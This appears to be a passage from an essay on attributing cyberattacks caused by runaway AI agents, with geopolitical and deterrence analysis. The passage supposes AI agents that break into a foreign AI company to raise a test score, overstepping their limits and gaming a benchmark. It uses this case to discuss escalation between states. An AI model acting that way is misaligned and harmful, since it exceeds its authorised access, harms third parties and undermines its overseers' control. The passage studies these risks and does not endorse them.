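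These delays create a new problem for a government trying to identify an attacker. If Beijing had asked Washington on 14 July whether Americans had broken into a Chinese AI company, American officials could have checked with their intelligence agencies and with OpenAI, and sincerely but wrongly said no. When Beijing later learned that the attack did come from the United States, it could easily have concluded that the denial was a lie.

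The usual ways of identifying the attacker also work less well for an intrusion like this. Blagden (2020) argues that a state using cyberattacks to coerce another can be identified by its interests, because it wants something from its victim. Agents that want a better test score have no political demand. Investigators might still infer one, since a break-in at a company that holds valuable AI models looks much like espionage.

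States could also hide behind such accidents. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a rival government orders ten serious intrusions into a country's AI laboratories each year, and runaway agents cause two. Someone who blamed the rival every time would be right in 83% of cases. If runaway agents caused 20 intrusions a year, that would fall to a third. *Deterrence with imperfect attribution* presents a model in which one attacker's aggression makes the others less suspect, so they become more aggressive too. Runaway agents don't plan around a threat of retaliation as a government would, but their intrusions could still make governments less suspect and so more willing to attack.

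The home government may have failed in its duty to prevent harm abroad even if it did not order the attack. The victim might then demand records, compensation or better controls, but would have a much weaker case for a military response. The West Point cadets could retaliate against insurgents instead of Iran, but a government facing runaway agents could strike only the company that ran them, and perhaps its data centre. That would be an attack on a rival's AI project, which the rival could read as a warning, the start of a war or a bid for monopoly.
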